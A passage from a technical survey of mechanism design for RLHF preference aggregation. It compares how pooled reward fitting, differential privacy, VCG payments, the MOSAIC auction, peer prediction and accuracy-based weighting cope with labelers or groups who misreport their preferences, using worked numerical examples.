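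An exact match is impossible if the target requires certainty, as when everyone agrees on every question, because a model of this kind always leaves some chance of the other answer. The developer can make that chance as small as they like. For the theorem to apply, the deployed model must also choose at random with the fitted probabilities. If the developer makes it always give the likelier answer, the one person who dislikes detail loses all her influence.

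### When pooled feedback is strategyproof

Voting on each question also explains why pooled RLHF is strategyproof when every labeler always marks the answer she prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the fitted model then has the same impact as such a vote, with each person's vote weighted by her share of the labels. As before, this assumes that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and that the model samples its answers from its learned probabilities.

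The other findings about RLHF seem to contradict this, but they concern different labels and different training methods.

| Training method | Labels | How it combines people | How the model answers | What a lie can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | Always the favorite | One fit to all labels | At random, with learned probabilities | Nothing |
| Pooled RLHF | Bradley–Terry, with honest mistakes | One fit to all labels | At random, with learned probabilities | Gain at most 0.28 times the liar's share of the labels |
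| Pooled RLHF as a Borda count | Always the favorite | One fit to all labels | Always the highest-scoring answer | Change the winner by ranking a rival last |
| Pessimistic Social Welfare | Bradley–Terry, with honest mistakes | Adds up separate reward estimates | Always the highest-scoring answer | Overturn the result with one false report |

An honest labeler's choices are noisy, so she can gain by exaggerating her preferences. If the reward gap between two answers is $g$, she marks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{g})$ when honest, and she can gain by always marking the better one. If she supplies a share $\lambda$ of the labels, her gain is $\lambda g/(1+e^{g})$, which is largest when $g$ is about 1.28 and never exceeds $0.28\lambda$. With many labelers, each share is small, so pooled RLHF is approximately strategyproof under these assumptions, whatever people's preferences are.

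When a developer fits one reward model to everyone's labels, a labeler's influence is limited because she can't supply more than her share of the labels. Estimating each person's reward separately and adding the estimates removes this limit. A labeler can then, by answering consistently, appear to have a preference strong enough to outweigh those of many others.

Misreporting can change the output of a model that always gives its highest-scoring answer, even when honest labels are noiseless. In the earlier vote over four answers, every honest label was noiseless, yet one supporter of B could make B win by misreporting.

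Labelers can also gain by misreporting when the training comparisons differ from the choices users later face. Suppose the developer trains on pairs that differ either in friendliness alone or in both friendliness and detail, but users later face only choices about detail. A labeler who likes detail a little and dislikes friendliness a lot would reject an answer with both if she reported honestly. She does better by marking it as preferred, because the fitted model then gives detail more weight.

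### Privacy as a limit on influence

Someone who supplies only a small share of the labels can gain only a limited amount by lying, and a developer can build the same kind of limit into other rules. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) does this with differential privacy, which was designed to keep a published result from revealing any one person's data. A rule is $\epsilon$-differentially private if changing one person's report changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. This hides each person's report and also keeps its effect on the outcome small.

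*Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture notes, measures each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. If a mechanism is differentially private with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a person's lie can multiply their expected utility by at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. Since utility can't exceed 1, they can gain at most $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.095. The limit holds whatever people's preferences are, so they don't have to be single-peaked, and features don't have to be independent.

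McSherry and Talwar's method chooses outcomes at random but strongly favors those with high scores. Suppose 900 people prefer answer A by 0.01 each and 100 prefer B by 1 each, so honest reports total 9 for A and 100 for B. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method picks each answer with probability proportional to $e^{0.05 \times \text{total}}$, so it picks B 99% of the time. With a tenth as many people in the same proportions, it picks B only 61% of the time. Privacy therefore reduces welfare much more in small groups.

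If one of the 900 claimed a preference of 1 instead of 0.01, the chance of A would rise only from 1.05% to 1.10%. No report makes much difference to her, so she has almost no reason either to lie or to be honest. But if all 900 exaggerate in this way, A's total rises to 900 and A wins almost every time.

*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) addresses this weakness by occasionally using a different rule that leaves people worse off if they lie. If each person's utility depends only on her own information, the combined mechanism is exactly strategyproof. With $N$ people, it comes within roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the best outcome, provided no single report affects the developer's objective much.

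The protection weakens quickly when people coordinate. Ten people acting together can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{10\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this raises the limit on each member's gain from 0.095 to 0.63. For a group of 50 the limit is 0.99, which is almost no limit. The same applies to one labeler who supplies many labels. If the developer protects each label with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a labeler who supplies 100 of them can also gain as much as 0.63. The privacy guarantee therefore has to cover everything a person contributes, and a developer who lets one person open several accounts loses even that protection.

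### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it assumes | Guarantee against lying | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median on a line | One setting, single-peaked preferences | Exact | Ignores distance from the median |
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Independent features, good coverage | Approximate, but the published bound has a gap | Many labels per person; can go against strong minorities |
| Vote on each question | Two answers per question, known preferences | Exact | Ignores strength of preference |
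| Compiled random dictatorship | The same, with shares fixed in advance | Exact | Misses compromises; answers vary at random |
| Pooled RLHF, noiseless labels | Same questions in training and use, random answers | Exact | Ignores strength of preference |
| Differential privacy | Bounded utilities, many people | Approximate, weak against groups | Random errors, especially in small groups |

Of these rules, only the private one can account for how strongly people say they feel, and it depends on them not exaggerating when they would lose nothing by doing so.

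## Payments that charge each group for its effect on the model

If exaggerating costs people money, a developer can use their reports of how strongly they feel without relying on their restraint. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to set the charges when a company fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals of a city. The groups share most of their values but differ in emphasis, and a separate model for each would be too expensive.

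Group $i$ reports its number of members, $w_i$, and a reward model, $r_i$, that scores every possible answer. The provider then trains a model $\pi$, a probability distribution over answers, to maximize

$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\pi) - D(\pi),$$

where $v_i(\pi)$ is the average reward that $\pi$ gives a member of group $i$, and $D(\pi)$ is a penalty for moving away from the initial model. This is the usual RLHF objective with the groups' total reward in place of a single reward. To stop groups from simply reporting larger numbers, the provider requires scores of zero or more that either sum to 1 or have a maximum of 1. A group's utility is its members' total reward minus what it pays.

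### Why groups lie when reports are free

Suppose first that the provider charges nothing. A group that likes all answers equally has no reason to lie. According to Theorem 4.2, any group that likes some answers better than others and gives every answer a score above zero has a lie that helps it whatever the other groups report. The group lowers the score it reports for its least favorite answer and, if scores must sum to 1, adds the difference to its favorite.

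A group whose least favorite answer already scores zero can't use this lie. Theorem 4.3 covers most such groups, and here the best lie depends on what the others report. The most common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(\pi) = \lambda\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With this penalty, the theorem's condition reduces to a simple comparison. A group gains by slightly overstating any answer that it likes better than the trained model's average output, and by understating any answer that it likes less. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to a group. If the model gives it an average reward of 0.4, it should overstate the middle answer, and if the average is 0.7, it should understate it.

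Theorem 4.3 in the paper's main text omits the appendix's condition that some answer must score strictly between 0 and 1. If a group gives one answer a score of 1 and the other 0, its honest report is already as extreme as the rules allow, so it can gain from lying only by claiming more members.

### What each group pays

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, named after three economists, charges each participant for the loss that their participation causes everyone else. Sun and colleagues' version also counts any increase in the penalty as part of that loss. To find group $i$'s charge, the provider trains a second model, $\pi_{-i}$, as if the group did not exist, and compares how well the two models serve the others:

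$$p_i = \Big[\sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(\pi_{-i}) - D(\pi_{-i})\Big] - \Big[\sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(\pi) - D(\pi)\Big].$$

Subtracting this from the group's own reward, $w_i v_i(\pi)$, gives its utility:

$$\Big[w_i v_i(\pi) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(\pi) - D(\pi)\Big] - \Big[\sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(\pi_{-i}) - D(\pi_{-i})\Big].$$

The group can't change the second bracket, because $\pi_{-i}$ doesn't depend on its report. The first bracket is the provider's objective, calculated with the group's true rewards. If the group is honest, the provider chooses the model that maximizes this bracket. The group therefore can't gain by lying, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

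An honest group also does at least as well as it would by staying out and using $\pi_{-i}$ for free. With a KL penalty, the charge is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{-i}$, so a group pays more the further it moves the model.

### Two groups and two answers

Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and the initial model gives each with probability 0.5. The KL penalty has a weight of 1, and each group has one member. Group 1 values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, while group 2 values A at 0.3 and B at 0.7.

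The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to its initial probability times $e^{\text{total reward}}$. Honest reports total 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B, so the model gives A with probability $1/(1+e^{0.2})$, or 45%, and group 1's average reward is 0.490. If group 1 reports (1, 0) instead, the totals become 1.3 and 0.7, the model gives A 65% of the time, and group 1's average reward rises to 0.529.

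To find group 1's charge, the provider first trains a model for group 2 alone. This model gives A 40% of the time, and group 2's reward minus the penalty is 0.520. Adding an honest report from group 1 lowers that figure to 0.515, so group 1 pays about 0.005. If group 1 reports (1, 0) instead, the figure falls to 0.399 and group 1 pays 0.121.

| Group 1 reports | Chance of A | Group 1's reward | Payment | Net utility |
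|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 40% | 0.480 | 0 | 0.480 |
| (0.6, 0.4), the truth | 45% | 0.490 | 0.005 | **0.485** |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.480 |
| (1, 0) | 65% | 0.529 | 0.121 | 0.408 |

Group 1 would pay about 0.005 even if group 2 had the same preferences. Together the groups would move the model further from its starting point than either would choose alone, and each pays for its part in that extra movement.

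### How much freedom the provider has

Sun and colleagues prove that, under any penalty for which similar reports produce similar models, including the KL penalty, every payment rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy equals the VCG payment plus an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The provider can therefore add a flat fee or rebate, but can't change how quickly the charge rises as a group exaggerates.

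When two reports are nearly identical, the difference in charge must match what a group gains by switching between them. Otherwise, a group with one set of preferences would pretend to have the other. Adding up many such small steps determines the difference in charge between any two reports. This argument doesn't directly apply to group size, because a group can't go from three members to four in small steps. For size, the proof uses the fact that when a group likes every answer equally, its size doesn't affect the trained model. Its charge therefore can't depend on its size either, which links the charges for different sizes.

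These results also limit how much of the training cost the provider can recover. In the example, group 1 pays 0.005 and group 2 pays 0.020, whatever the training cost. A flat fee could cover the rest, but Theorem 4.11 implies that any such fee will sometimes leave a group worse off than having no model and paying nothing.

Providers also have only imperfect estimates of each group's rewards. If the estimates are never off by more than $\epsilon$ for any answer, a group of $w_i$ members can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ by misreporting its rewards. With errors of up to 0.01, the limit is 0.02 per member, which is well below the 0.077 that group 1 loses by reporting (1, 0) but more than the 0.005 it loses by reporting (0.7, 0.3). It is also hard to keep the error within $\epsilon$ for every answer when people's comparisons cover the possible answers poorly.

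### Tests with Llama-2

Sun and colleagues tested the payments with Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta. In one game, group 1 wanted harmless replies and group 2 wanted funny ones. In the other, both groups wanted summaries of Reddit posts but differed over whether faithfulness or overall quality mattered more. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To avoid retraining for every possible report, the researchers trained a separate model for each group, using that group's reward model, and blended the two trained models in various proportions. They then used the training rule to pick the best blend.

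Group 1 lied either by overstating its size or by exaggerating its disagreement with group 2, subtracting some of group 2's reward from its own. Both lies raised its reward, but once it had to pay, honesty gave it the highest net utility in every case.

The researchers also ran simulations with three groups, using published scores for models trained to be helpful, harmless or funny. Group 1 had four members and wanted helpfulness, group 2 had five and wanted harmlessness, and group 3 had three and wanted humor. The table shows the results when group 1 overstated its size.

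| Size group 1 reports | Its total reward | Payment | Net utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | **0.43** | **6.94** |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | **0.43** | **6.94** |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Claiming six members changed nothing, presumably because the same blend was still the best available. Subtracting other groups' rewards had similar effects. In a game where group 1 had three members, the lie raised its reward from 0.79 to 2.66 but lowered its net utility from 0.79 to −1.04.

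A group that misreports its preferences slightly loses very little. In 100,000 random games with five groups and ten answers, group 1 moved some of its reported score from its least favorite answer to its favorite. Moving 0.001 raised its reward by about 0.001 and lowered its net utility by only 0.00001. Doubling the amount moved roughly quadrupled the loss in net utility. A group that made a small mistake about its own preferences or the charges would therefore have little reason to correct it.

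The VCG argument guarantees that honesty is best whenever the rule picks the best model from a fixed list, so the outcome of these tests was known in advance. The tests are more useful for showing that simple lies benefit the groups that tell them when there are no charges, and how large the charges are. They used reward models in place of people. In practice, the provider would have to build the blends from reported reward models, so a false report could change the list, a case the VCG argument doesn't cover.

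### Auctions for influence over a reply

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply. For example, if a user asks how to learn an instrument online, the advertisers might be a company that gives music lessons and one that sells instruments. The auction is designed to maximize the advertisers' total reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference model built to help the user.

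Soumalias and colleagues reject the standard VCG payment because the platform can't find the best possible model for every query. If it uses an approximation, a bidder may be able to get a better outcome by lying. Sun and colleagues' method has the same problem, because their result on noise covers errors in the reported rewards but not a failure to find the best model.

MOSAIC instead generates a short list of candidate replies and picks one at random, favoring those with higher total reported reward. Honesty is a dominant strategy however short the list is. An honest advertiser's expected utility after payment is

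$$\tau\log\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_{-i}(y_j)\,e^{r_i(y_j)/\tau},$$

where $M$ is the number of candidates, $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\pi_{-i}(y_j)$ is the chance that the auction would pick reply $y_j$ if the advertiser had no interest in any of them. With group 1's numbers, the formula gives $\log(0.401e^{0.6} + 0.599e^{0.4}) = 0.485$, exactly its net utility under the VCG payment. The two agree because MOSAIC finds the exact optimum for the candidates on its list. A provider can therefore keep the guarantee of honesty by choosing perfectly from a short list, provided the bids don't affect what is on it.

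The list has to include replies that advertisers want, but an ordinary chatbot rarely mentions their brands. The platform therefore generates candidate replies with a model given a short description of each advertiser, then corrects the probabilities to account for this. The advertisers write these descriptions, so Soumalias and colleagues want them to be factual and easy to verify.

In 1,250 runs with Llama-2 7B and two advertisers, the auction came close to the estimated optimum with 20 candidate replies, using about as much computing as five ordinary queries. Advertisers gained on average by taking part, but the auction can't guarantee a gain for every advertiser, because a reply can hurt a company whether or not it bids.

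An earlier auction by Duetting and colleagues sells influence over each successive token (a word or part of a word). Sun and colleagues note that it addresses how outcomes respond to bids, not misreported preferences. According to Soumalias and colleagues, advertisers can easily manipulate it if they can misreport their language models. An advertiser could also pay for a sentence leading up to its brand name and then lose the auction for the name itself.

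### Training models that nobody will use

Under Sun and colleagues' method, a provider with ten groups has to train eleven models but deploys only one. They suggest two approximations that need less training. The first uses versions saved during the main training run in place of the models trained without each group. This needs no extra training, but the saved versions depend on everyone's reports, so the method no longer guarantees honesty. The second trains each comparison model for a shorter time. Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy, but a poorly trained comparison model may serve the other groups worse than the final model does, and the provider would then have to pay the excluded group instead of charging it.

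MOSAIC largely avoids this extra computation. Once the platform has each advertiser's scores for the candidate replies, it can leave out one advertiser and recalculate the probabilities without more training. But it has to generate and score several candidates for every query, whereas a fine-tuned model needs the extra computation only once.

### What money measures

VCG payments compare preferences in money, so they can't distinguish a strong preference from a large budget. Suppose group 1 is rich and would pay three times as much for a unit of reward as the provider assumes. Its best report is then (0.8, 0.2), which raises the chance of A from 45% to 55%. Claiming three members instead of one would have the same effect.

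A public chatbot that charged for influence over its political answers would favor the views of people with money. Favoring those who can pay more may not matter among advertisers, because an auction is meant to measure what an advertisement is worth to them. It is also less of a problem among departments whose budgets come from the same firm. The chatbot's developer could instead give everyone an equal budget of credits. But if people had no other use for the credits, they would lose nothing by spending them all, and the charge would no longer discourage exaggeration.

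### Groups that act together

The guarantee of honesty covers only a group acting alone, so groups can sometimes gain by misreporting together. Suppose a third group with group 1's preferences joins the example. If everyone is honest, the model gives each answer half of the time, and groups 1 and 3 each have a net utility of 0.495. If groups 1 and 3 both report (0.7, 0.3), the model gives A 60% of the time, and their net utilities rise to 0.500 each. Group 2's reward falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

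The agreement is hard to enforce. If group 1 goes back to reporting honestly while group 3 still exaggerates, group 1's net utility rises to 0.505 and group 3's falls to 0.490. Departments that deal with one another every year might keep the agreement anyway, but advertisers who compete for the same customers probably would not.

A group can also lower its bill without lying about its preferences, by splitting in two. Groups 1 and 3 pay 0.010 in total as separate groups, but would pay 0.020 as a single group with two members. A firm knows how many departments it has, but a website that lets people register as groups would have to check who they are to prevent this.

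### Charging labelers

Kleine Buening and colleagues' objection that payments are often impractical applies most clearly to labelers, who usually receive money for their work. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes charging them. In this scheme, a labeler reports how probable each answer should be instead of picking one.

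They begin with a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one labeler's opinion is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8), honest reports produce (1/3, 2/3). By reporting (13/15, 2/15), the first labeler gets exactly (0.6, 0.4), no matter how many people disagree with her.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to choose the distribution with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and to charge each labeler for how much further she moves it from the others' opinions. Suppose two labelers have opinions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and distance is the KL divergence of an opinion from the chosen distribution. That distribution is then the average of the two reports. If both are honest, the first labeler loses 0.081 because the average differs from her opinion, and pays 0.092, for a total loss of 0.173. If she reports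 (1, 0) instead, the average matches her opinion, but she pays 0.335. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy under this scheme, but their experiments don't test the payments.

They acknowledge that current RLHF doesn't charge labelers, but suggest that governments could do so through taxes, or AI companies through negative payments. For example, a company could pay each labeler a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it. The fee wouldn't affect incentives, because it doesn't depend on what the labeler reports.

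The deduction creates a different problem if the labeler cares only about keeping her fee and not about how the model turns out. She loses nothing if her report leaves the result where the others would have put it, so in the example she would report (0.2, 0.8) whatever she thought of the answers. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, she could avoid the charge by scoring all answers equally. VCG payments are designed to reveal how much people care about the outcome, while a developer who hires labelers usually wants their judgment of which answer is better.

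## Paying or weighting labelers by agreement and past accuracy

A developer would like to reward labelers for good judgment, but she usually has no correct answers to check their labels against, because if she had them she wouldn't need the labels. She can only compare each labeler's labels with those of others.

The simplest scheme pays a labeler whenever her label matches that of a randomly chosen peer. Suppose answer A comes from a newer model and answer B from an older one, and everyone knows that the newer model's answer is better 80% of the time. Each labeler reads both answers and forms an impression, which is right 70% of the time. A labeler whose impression favors B knows that she may be mistaken. By Bayes' rule, there is still a 63% chance that A is better, so she expects her peer to favor A with probability

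$$0.63 \times 0.7 + 0.37 \times 0.3 = 0.55.$$

She earns more by marking A. Labelers who favor A also mark A, so every label is the same and the developer learns nothing.

### Paying more for less common answers

The developer can correct this by paying more for a match on a less common answer. Before reading, each labeler has a 62% chance of favoring A and a 38% chance of favoring B. If the developer divides the reward for a match on each answer by that answer's probability, a match on A pays 1/0.62 = 1.61 units and a match on B pays 1/0.38 = 2.63. A labeler who favors B now expects to earn 0.89 units from marking A and 1.18 from marking B, so her best option is to answer honestly.

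This works because her own impression changes what she expects of her peer. If she favors B, the chance that her peer also favors B rises from 38% to 45%. A is still the more likely answer, but B is now more likely than it is under the developer's frequencies, and the adjusted payment rewards that difference.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed a general version called peer prediction. The developer treats each label as a forecast of the peer's label and pays the labeler for the forecast's accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected score for stating her true belief. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual label. In the example, marking A counts as forecasting a 66% chance that the peer marks A, and marking B counts as forecasting a 55% chance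 that the peer marks A. The developer calculates these forecasts, so the labeler only has to give her label.

The table shows the expected payment under each scheme if the peer is honest.

| Payment | Favors A, marks A | Favors A, marks B | Favors B, marks A | Favors B, marks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a match | **0.66** | 0.34 | **0.55** | 0.45 |
| Match divided by frequency | **1.07** | 0.89 | 0.89 | **1.18** |
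| Logarithmic score | **−0.640** | −0.665 | −0.713 | **−0.688** |

The developer can add a constant to every payment, or multiply every payment by the same positive number, without changing which label is best for the labeler. Miller and colleagues use the multiplier to reward effort. When the developer divides by frequency, a labeler who reads the answers averages 1.11 units, and one who marks them without reading averages 1. If reading takes 10 cents' worth of her time, a unit must be worth at least 92 cents to make reading worthwhile. Subtracting a constant lowers the developer's total cost, but the labeler may then owe money for some labels, so Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit in advance.

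Peer prediction requires the developer and the labelers to agree on how likely A is to be better and how reliable impressions are. Each labeler must also expect her peer to be honest, so honesty is only a Nash equilibrium. This is a weaker guarantee than that of VCG payments, which make honesty a dominant strategy.

### Agreeing without reading

There are other equilibria. If everyone always marks B, every label matches and pays 2.63 units, more than twice what honest labelers earn. A labeler who read the answers and marked A would match nobody.

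A smaller group can also make misreporting profitable. If more than 15% of labelers always mark A, a labeler who favors B and knows about them earns more by marking A too. The developer can solve this by recalculating the frequencies from recent labels, so that a match on A pays less as A becomes more common. Honest labeling is then the best response again. If everyone marks B, a match now pays only 1 unit, less than the 1.11 that honest labelers earn. Marking B without reading is still an equilibrium, but labelers no longer have a reason to prefer it.

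### The Bayesian truth serum

A developer often doesn't know the probabilities that peer prediction requires. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets around this by asking each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Let $f_k$ be the share of people who give answer $k$, $\bar g_k$ the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and $g_k$ her own prediction. If she gives answer $k$, her score is

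$$\log\frac{f_k}{\bar g_k} + c\sum_j f_j\log\frac{g_j}{f_j},$$

where $c$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

In the example, labelers who favor A predict that 66% will mark A, and those who favor B predict that 55% will mark A. If B is better, 70% of labelers favor it, but on average they predict that only 41% will mark B. If A is better, 30% favor B and the average prediction for B is 37%. A labeler who favors B thinks there is a 37% chance that B is better. Her expected score from the first part is therefore 0.07 if she marks B and −0.17 if she marks A.

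The original method needs many respondents who start from the same beliefs, though the developer doesn't have to know what those beliefs are. It also still has uninformative equilibria, such as one where everyone marks A, predicts that everyone else will, and scores zero. Honest labelers average 0.05 from the first part of the score, but labelers who all marked the answer they liked less and predicted the results correctly would average the same.

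*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented, so the researchers could tell when people falsely claimed to recognize something. The scoring heavily penalized these false claims, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. This is good evidence that the payments can work, but a claim to recognize something is easier to verify than a preference.

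The method can also cover matters of taste, such as a preference for red or white wine. According to *Collective Revelation*, results of this kind assume that each person's preference comes from something like an independent coin toss and everyone knows the distribution of those tosses. In practice, a wine drinker must treat her own taste as evidence about other people's.

### Paying a labeler who cares about the model

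These schemes assume that a labeler cares only about her pay. If she also cares about what the model learns, her expected loss from lying must outweigh that interest. When the developer divides by frequency, a labeler who favors B loses 0.29 units on average by marking A. If adding a false label for A to the training data is worth 50 cents to her, a unit must be worth at least \$1.75, and each match on B then pays \$4.60. A labeler who favors A loses only 0.18 units by marking B. To deter her from a lie worth 50 cents, the developer would have to pay \$7.51 for a match on B.

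A labeler probably has much less to gain from misreporting when the dataset is large, because one labeler among thousands can hardly change the model. Small payments may be enough to keep her honest, but perhaps not enough for one of ten experts who decide how a model discusses abortion. The developer also has to guess how much each labeler cares about what the model learns, and those who care most have a reason to hide it.

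### Using influence as the reward

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Each week, $N$ labelers report the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of their reports, releases it and observes which answer customers prefer. She then updates each labeler's weight:

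$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(q_{ij}-p_j\big)^2\right).$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is labeler $i$'s report on prompt $j$, $m$ is the number of prompts, and $p_j$ is 1 if customers prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise. The step size, $\alpha$, determines how quickly errors reduce a labeler's weight. All weights fall over time, but accurate labelers' weights fall more slowly.

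Hao and Duan assume that each labeler wants the largest total weight over all $T$ rounds. If she believes the first answer will win with probability $p$ and reports $q$, her expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

This is smallest when $q = p$, so she does best to report what she believes, whatever the other labelers report.

Whether a weighting rule rewards honesty depends on its exact form. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is 0 or 1, and a worker gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of it, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and zero otherwise. A worker who believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports honestly and 0.6 if she reports 0.8.

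They measure the developer's loss by regret, which here means her total squared error minus that of the most accurate labeler. With a step size of $\alpha = \frac23\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, they prove that

$$\text{Regret} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

The regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero, but slowly. With five labelers and 100 weekly rounds, the upper bound is 0.27 per round. A developer who ignored the labelers and always used a probability of 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25, so the guarantee is useless at that point. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take about 2,900 weeks, or 56 years. The rule may work much faster in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

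### Wanting weight and wanting a result

The proof of honesty applies to a labeler who wants weight for its own sake. Someone who wants to change the model may accept losing some. Suppose five labelers have equal weights, and one of them believes an answer has a 60% chance of being preferred but reports 100%. With the step size for 100 rounds, exaggerating like this on every prompt in a week lowers her expected weight by about 2% and moves each training target by 8 percentage points. If she exaggerates on only one prompt out of 50, she still moves that target by 8 points but lowers her expected weight by only 0.04%. In the last round, a lower weight doesn't reduce her influence, because the developer will never use her weight again.

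The rule is therefore weakest against a labeler who cares about one topic. She can build up weight by answering accurately on everything else, then misreport on the few prompts that matter to her and lose only a little of that weight.

### Simulations and facts that arrive later

In Hao and Duan's 2024 simulations, the weights came to reflect the labelers' accuracy, and the regret per round fell toward zero. Hao and Duan randomly generated the labelers' preferences and the customers' verdicts, so the simulations test the rule's arithmetic but not whether people respond to it honestly.

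The 2026 paper applies the rule to questions with factual answers, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is in use. Drivers or phone users report what they observe, and the platform later checks their reports against road sensors or transmission records. If these checks are wrong with probability $\epsilon$, a worker's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\epsilon$. For example, with an error rate of 10%, a worker who believes the probability that a road is congested is 0.80 would report 0.74.

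In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate worker's share of the total weight rose from 20% to over 90% within 500 rounds. In a variant where only one worker is asked per round, the chance of choosing the best worker reached nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds.

Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on recorded WiFi signals to judge whether radio channels were busy. Their rule did better than both the median and Hedge, a standard method that multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{error}}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. They measured the share of test questions that the tuned model got right and the original got wrong, so their measure does not count new mistakes caused by tuning.

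They blame Hedge's poor results on dishonest reports, but Hedge gives workers little reason to lie when each round has many prompts. With one prompt per round and a learning rate of 1, a worker who believes the probability is 0.80 does best to report 0.90. With 20 prompts whose outcomes are independent, her best report is 0.805. A lie that small seems unlikely to ruin the training data, so something else probably explains much of the difference.

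There is better evidence that rewards can encourage lying before the work begins. Hao and Duan cite research finding that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, falsely claimed to have the background, experience or devices that better-paid tasks required.

### What happens to honest minorities

It makes sense to give less weight to a driver's later reports if she reports a clear road during a traffic jam, because she was mistaken, but a labeler who likes formal answers when most people prefer casual ones has not made a mistake.

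If labelers are paid simply for agreement, a labeler whose taste is in the minority loses money by being honest. Suppose 80% of people prefer casual answers and she doesn't. She matches a peer 20% of the time when honest and 80% of the time when she follows the majority. Dividing the pay for each match by how common the label is removes the penalty, since both labels then pay 1 unit on average. But it gives her no reason to be honest either. If everyone already knows how common each taste is, she learns nothing new about her peer from her own taste, so peer prediction can't reward her for reporting it honestly.

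The adjusted payment can still penalize someone who knows that her view is rarer than the developer thinks. Suppose the developer expects 20% of labelers to prefer college chatbot answers that mention the Pell Grant. A low-income student who wants the chatbot to mention it knows that most of her peers are well off, so she expects only 10% to prefer those answers. On average, she earns 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 units for marking the answer she prefers and 0.90/0.80 = 1.13 units for marking the other.

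Comparing her only with other low-income students can create the opposite pressure. Suppose 90% of them want the grant mentioned, compared with 26% of all students. If the developer still divides by the overall frequencies, saying yes pays 3.46 units on average and saying no pays 0.14. Even low-income students who don't want to hear about the grant would say that they do. To avoid this, the developer would have to divide by the frequencies among low-income students.

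Weighting labelers by estimated reliability can penalize dissent even when no one is paid. The Dawid–Skene model, a common way to combine crowdsourced labels, estimates the correct answer and each labeler's reliability together, using only the labels. Hao and Duan prove that labelers can increase their weight under this method by siding with the majority. Suppose five labelers each start with an estimated reliability of 0.70, based on the equivalent of ten earlier labels, and four of them mark A. The fifth labeler's estimated reliability rises to 0.73 if she also marks A and falls to 0.64 if she marks B, even if B is correct.

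The 2024 version of Hao and Duan's own rule rewards labelers for agreeing with customers, though not with each other. Suppose customers choose casual answers 70% of the time. One labeler gives casual answers a 90% chance of being better, and another, who prefers formal answers, gives them 10%. Their average squared errors are 0.25 and 0.57. If the step size is set for five labelers and 100 rounds, the second labeler ends up with less than 2% of the first one's weight, although 30% of customers' choices match her taste.

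She could keep her weight by reporting 70%, which is what she should expect of customers. The proof of honesty doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a labeler's own preference is also her forecast of what customers will prefer. When the two differ, the rule rewards her for reporting the forecast. That suits a company that wants to please its average customer, but it hides the disagreement from a developer who wants to know what different people value.

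### Filtering feedback from ordinary users

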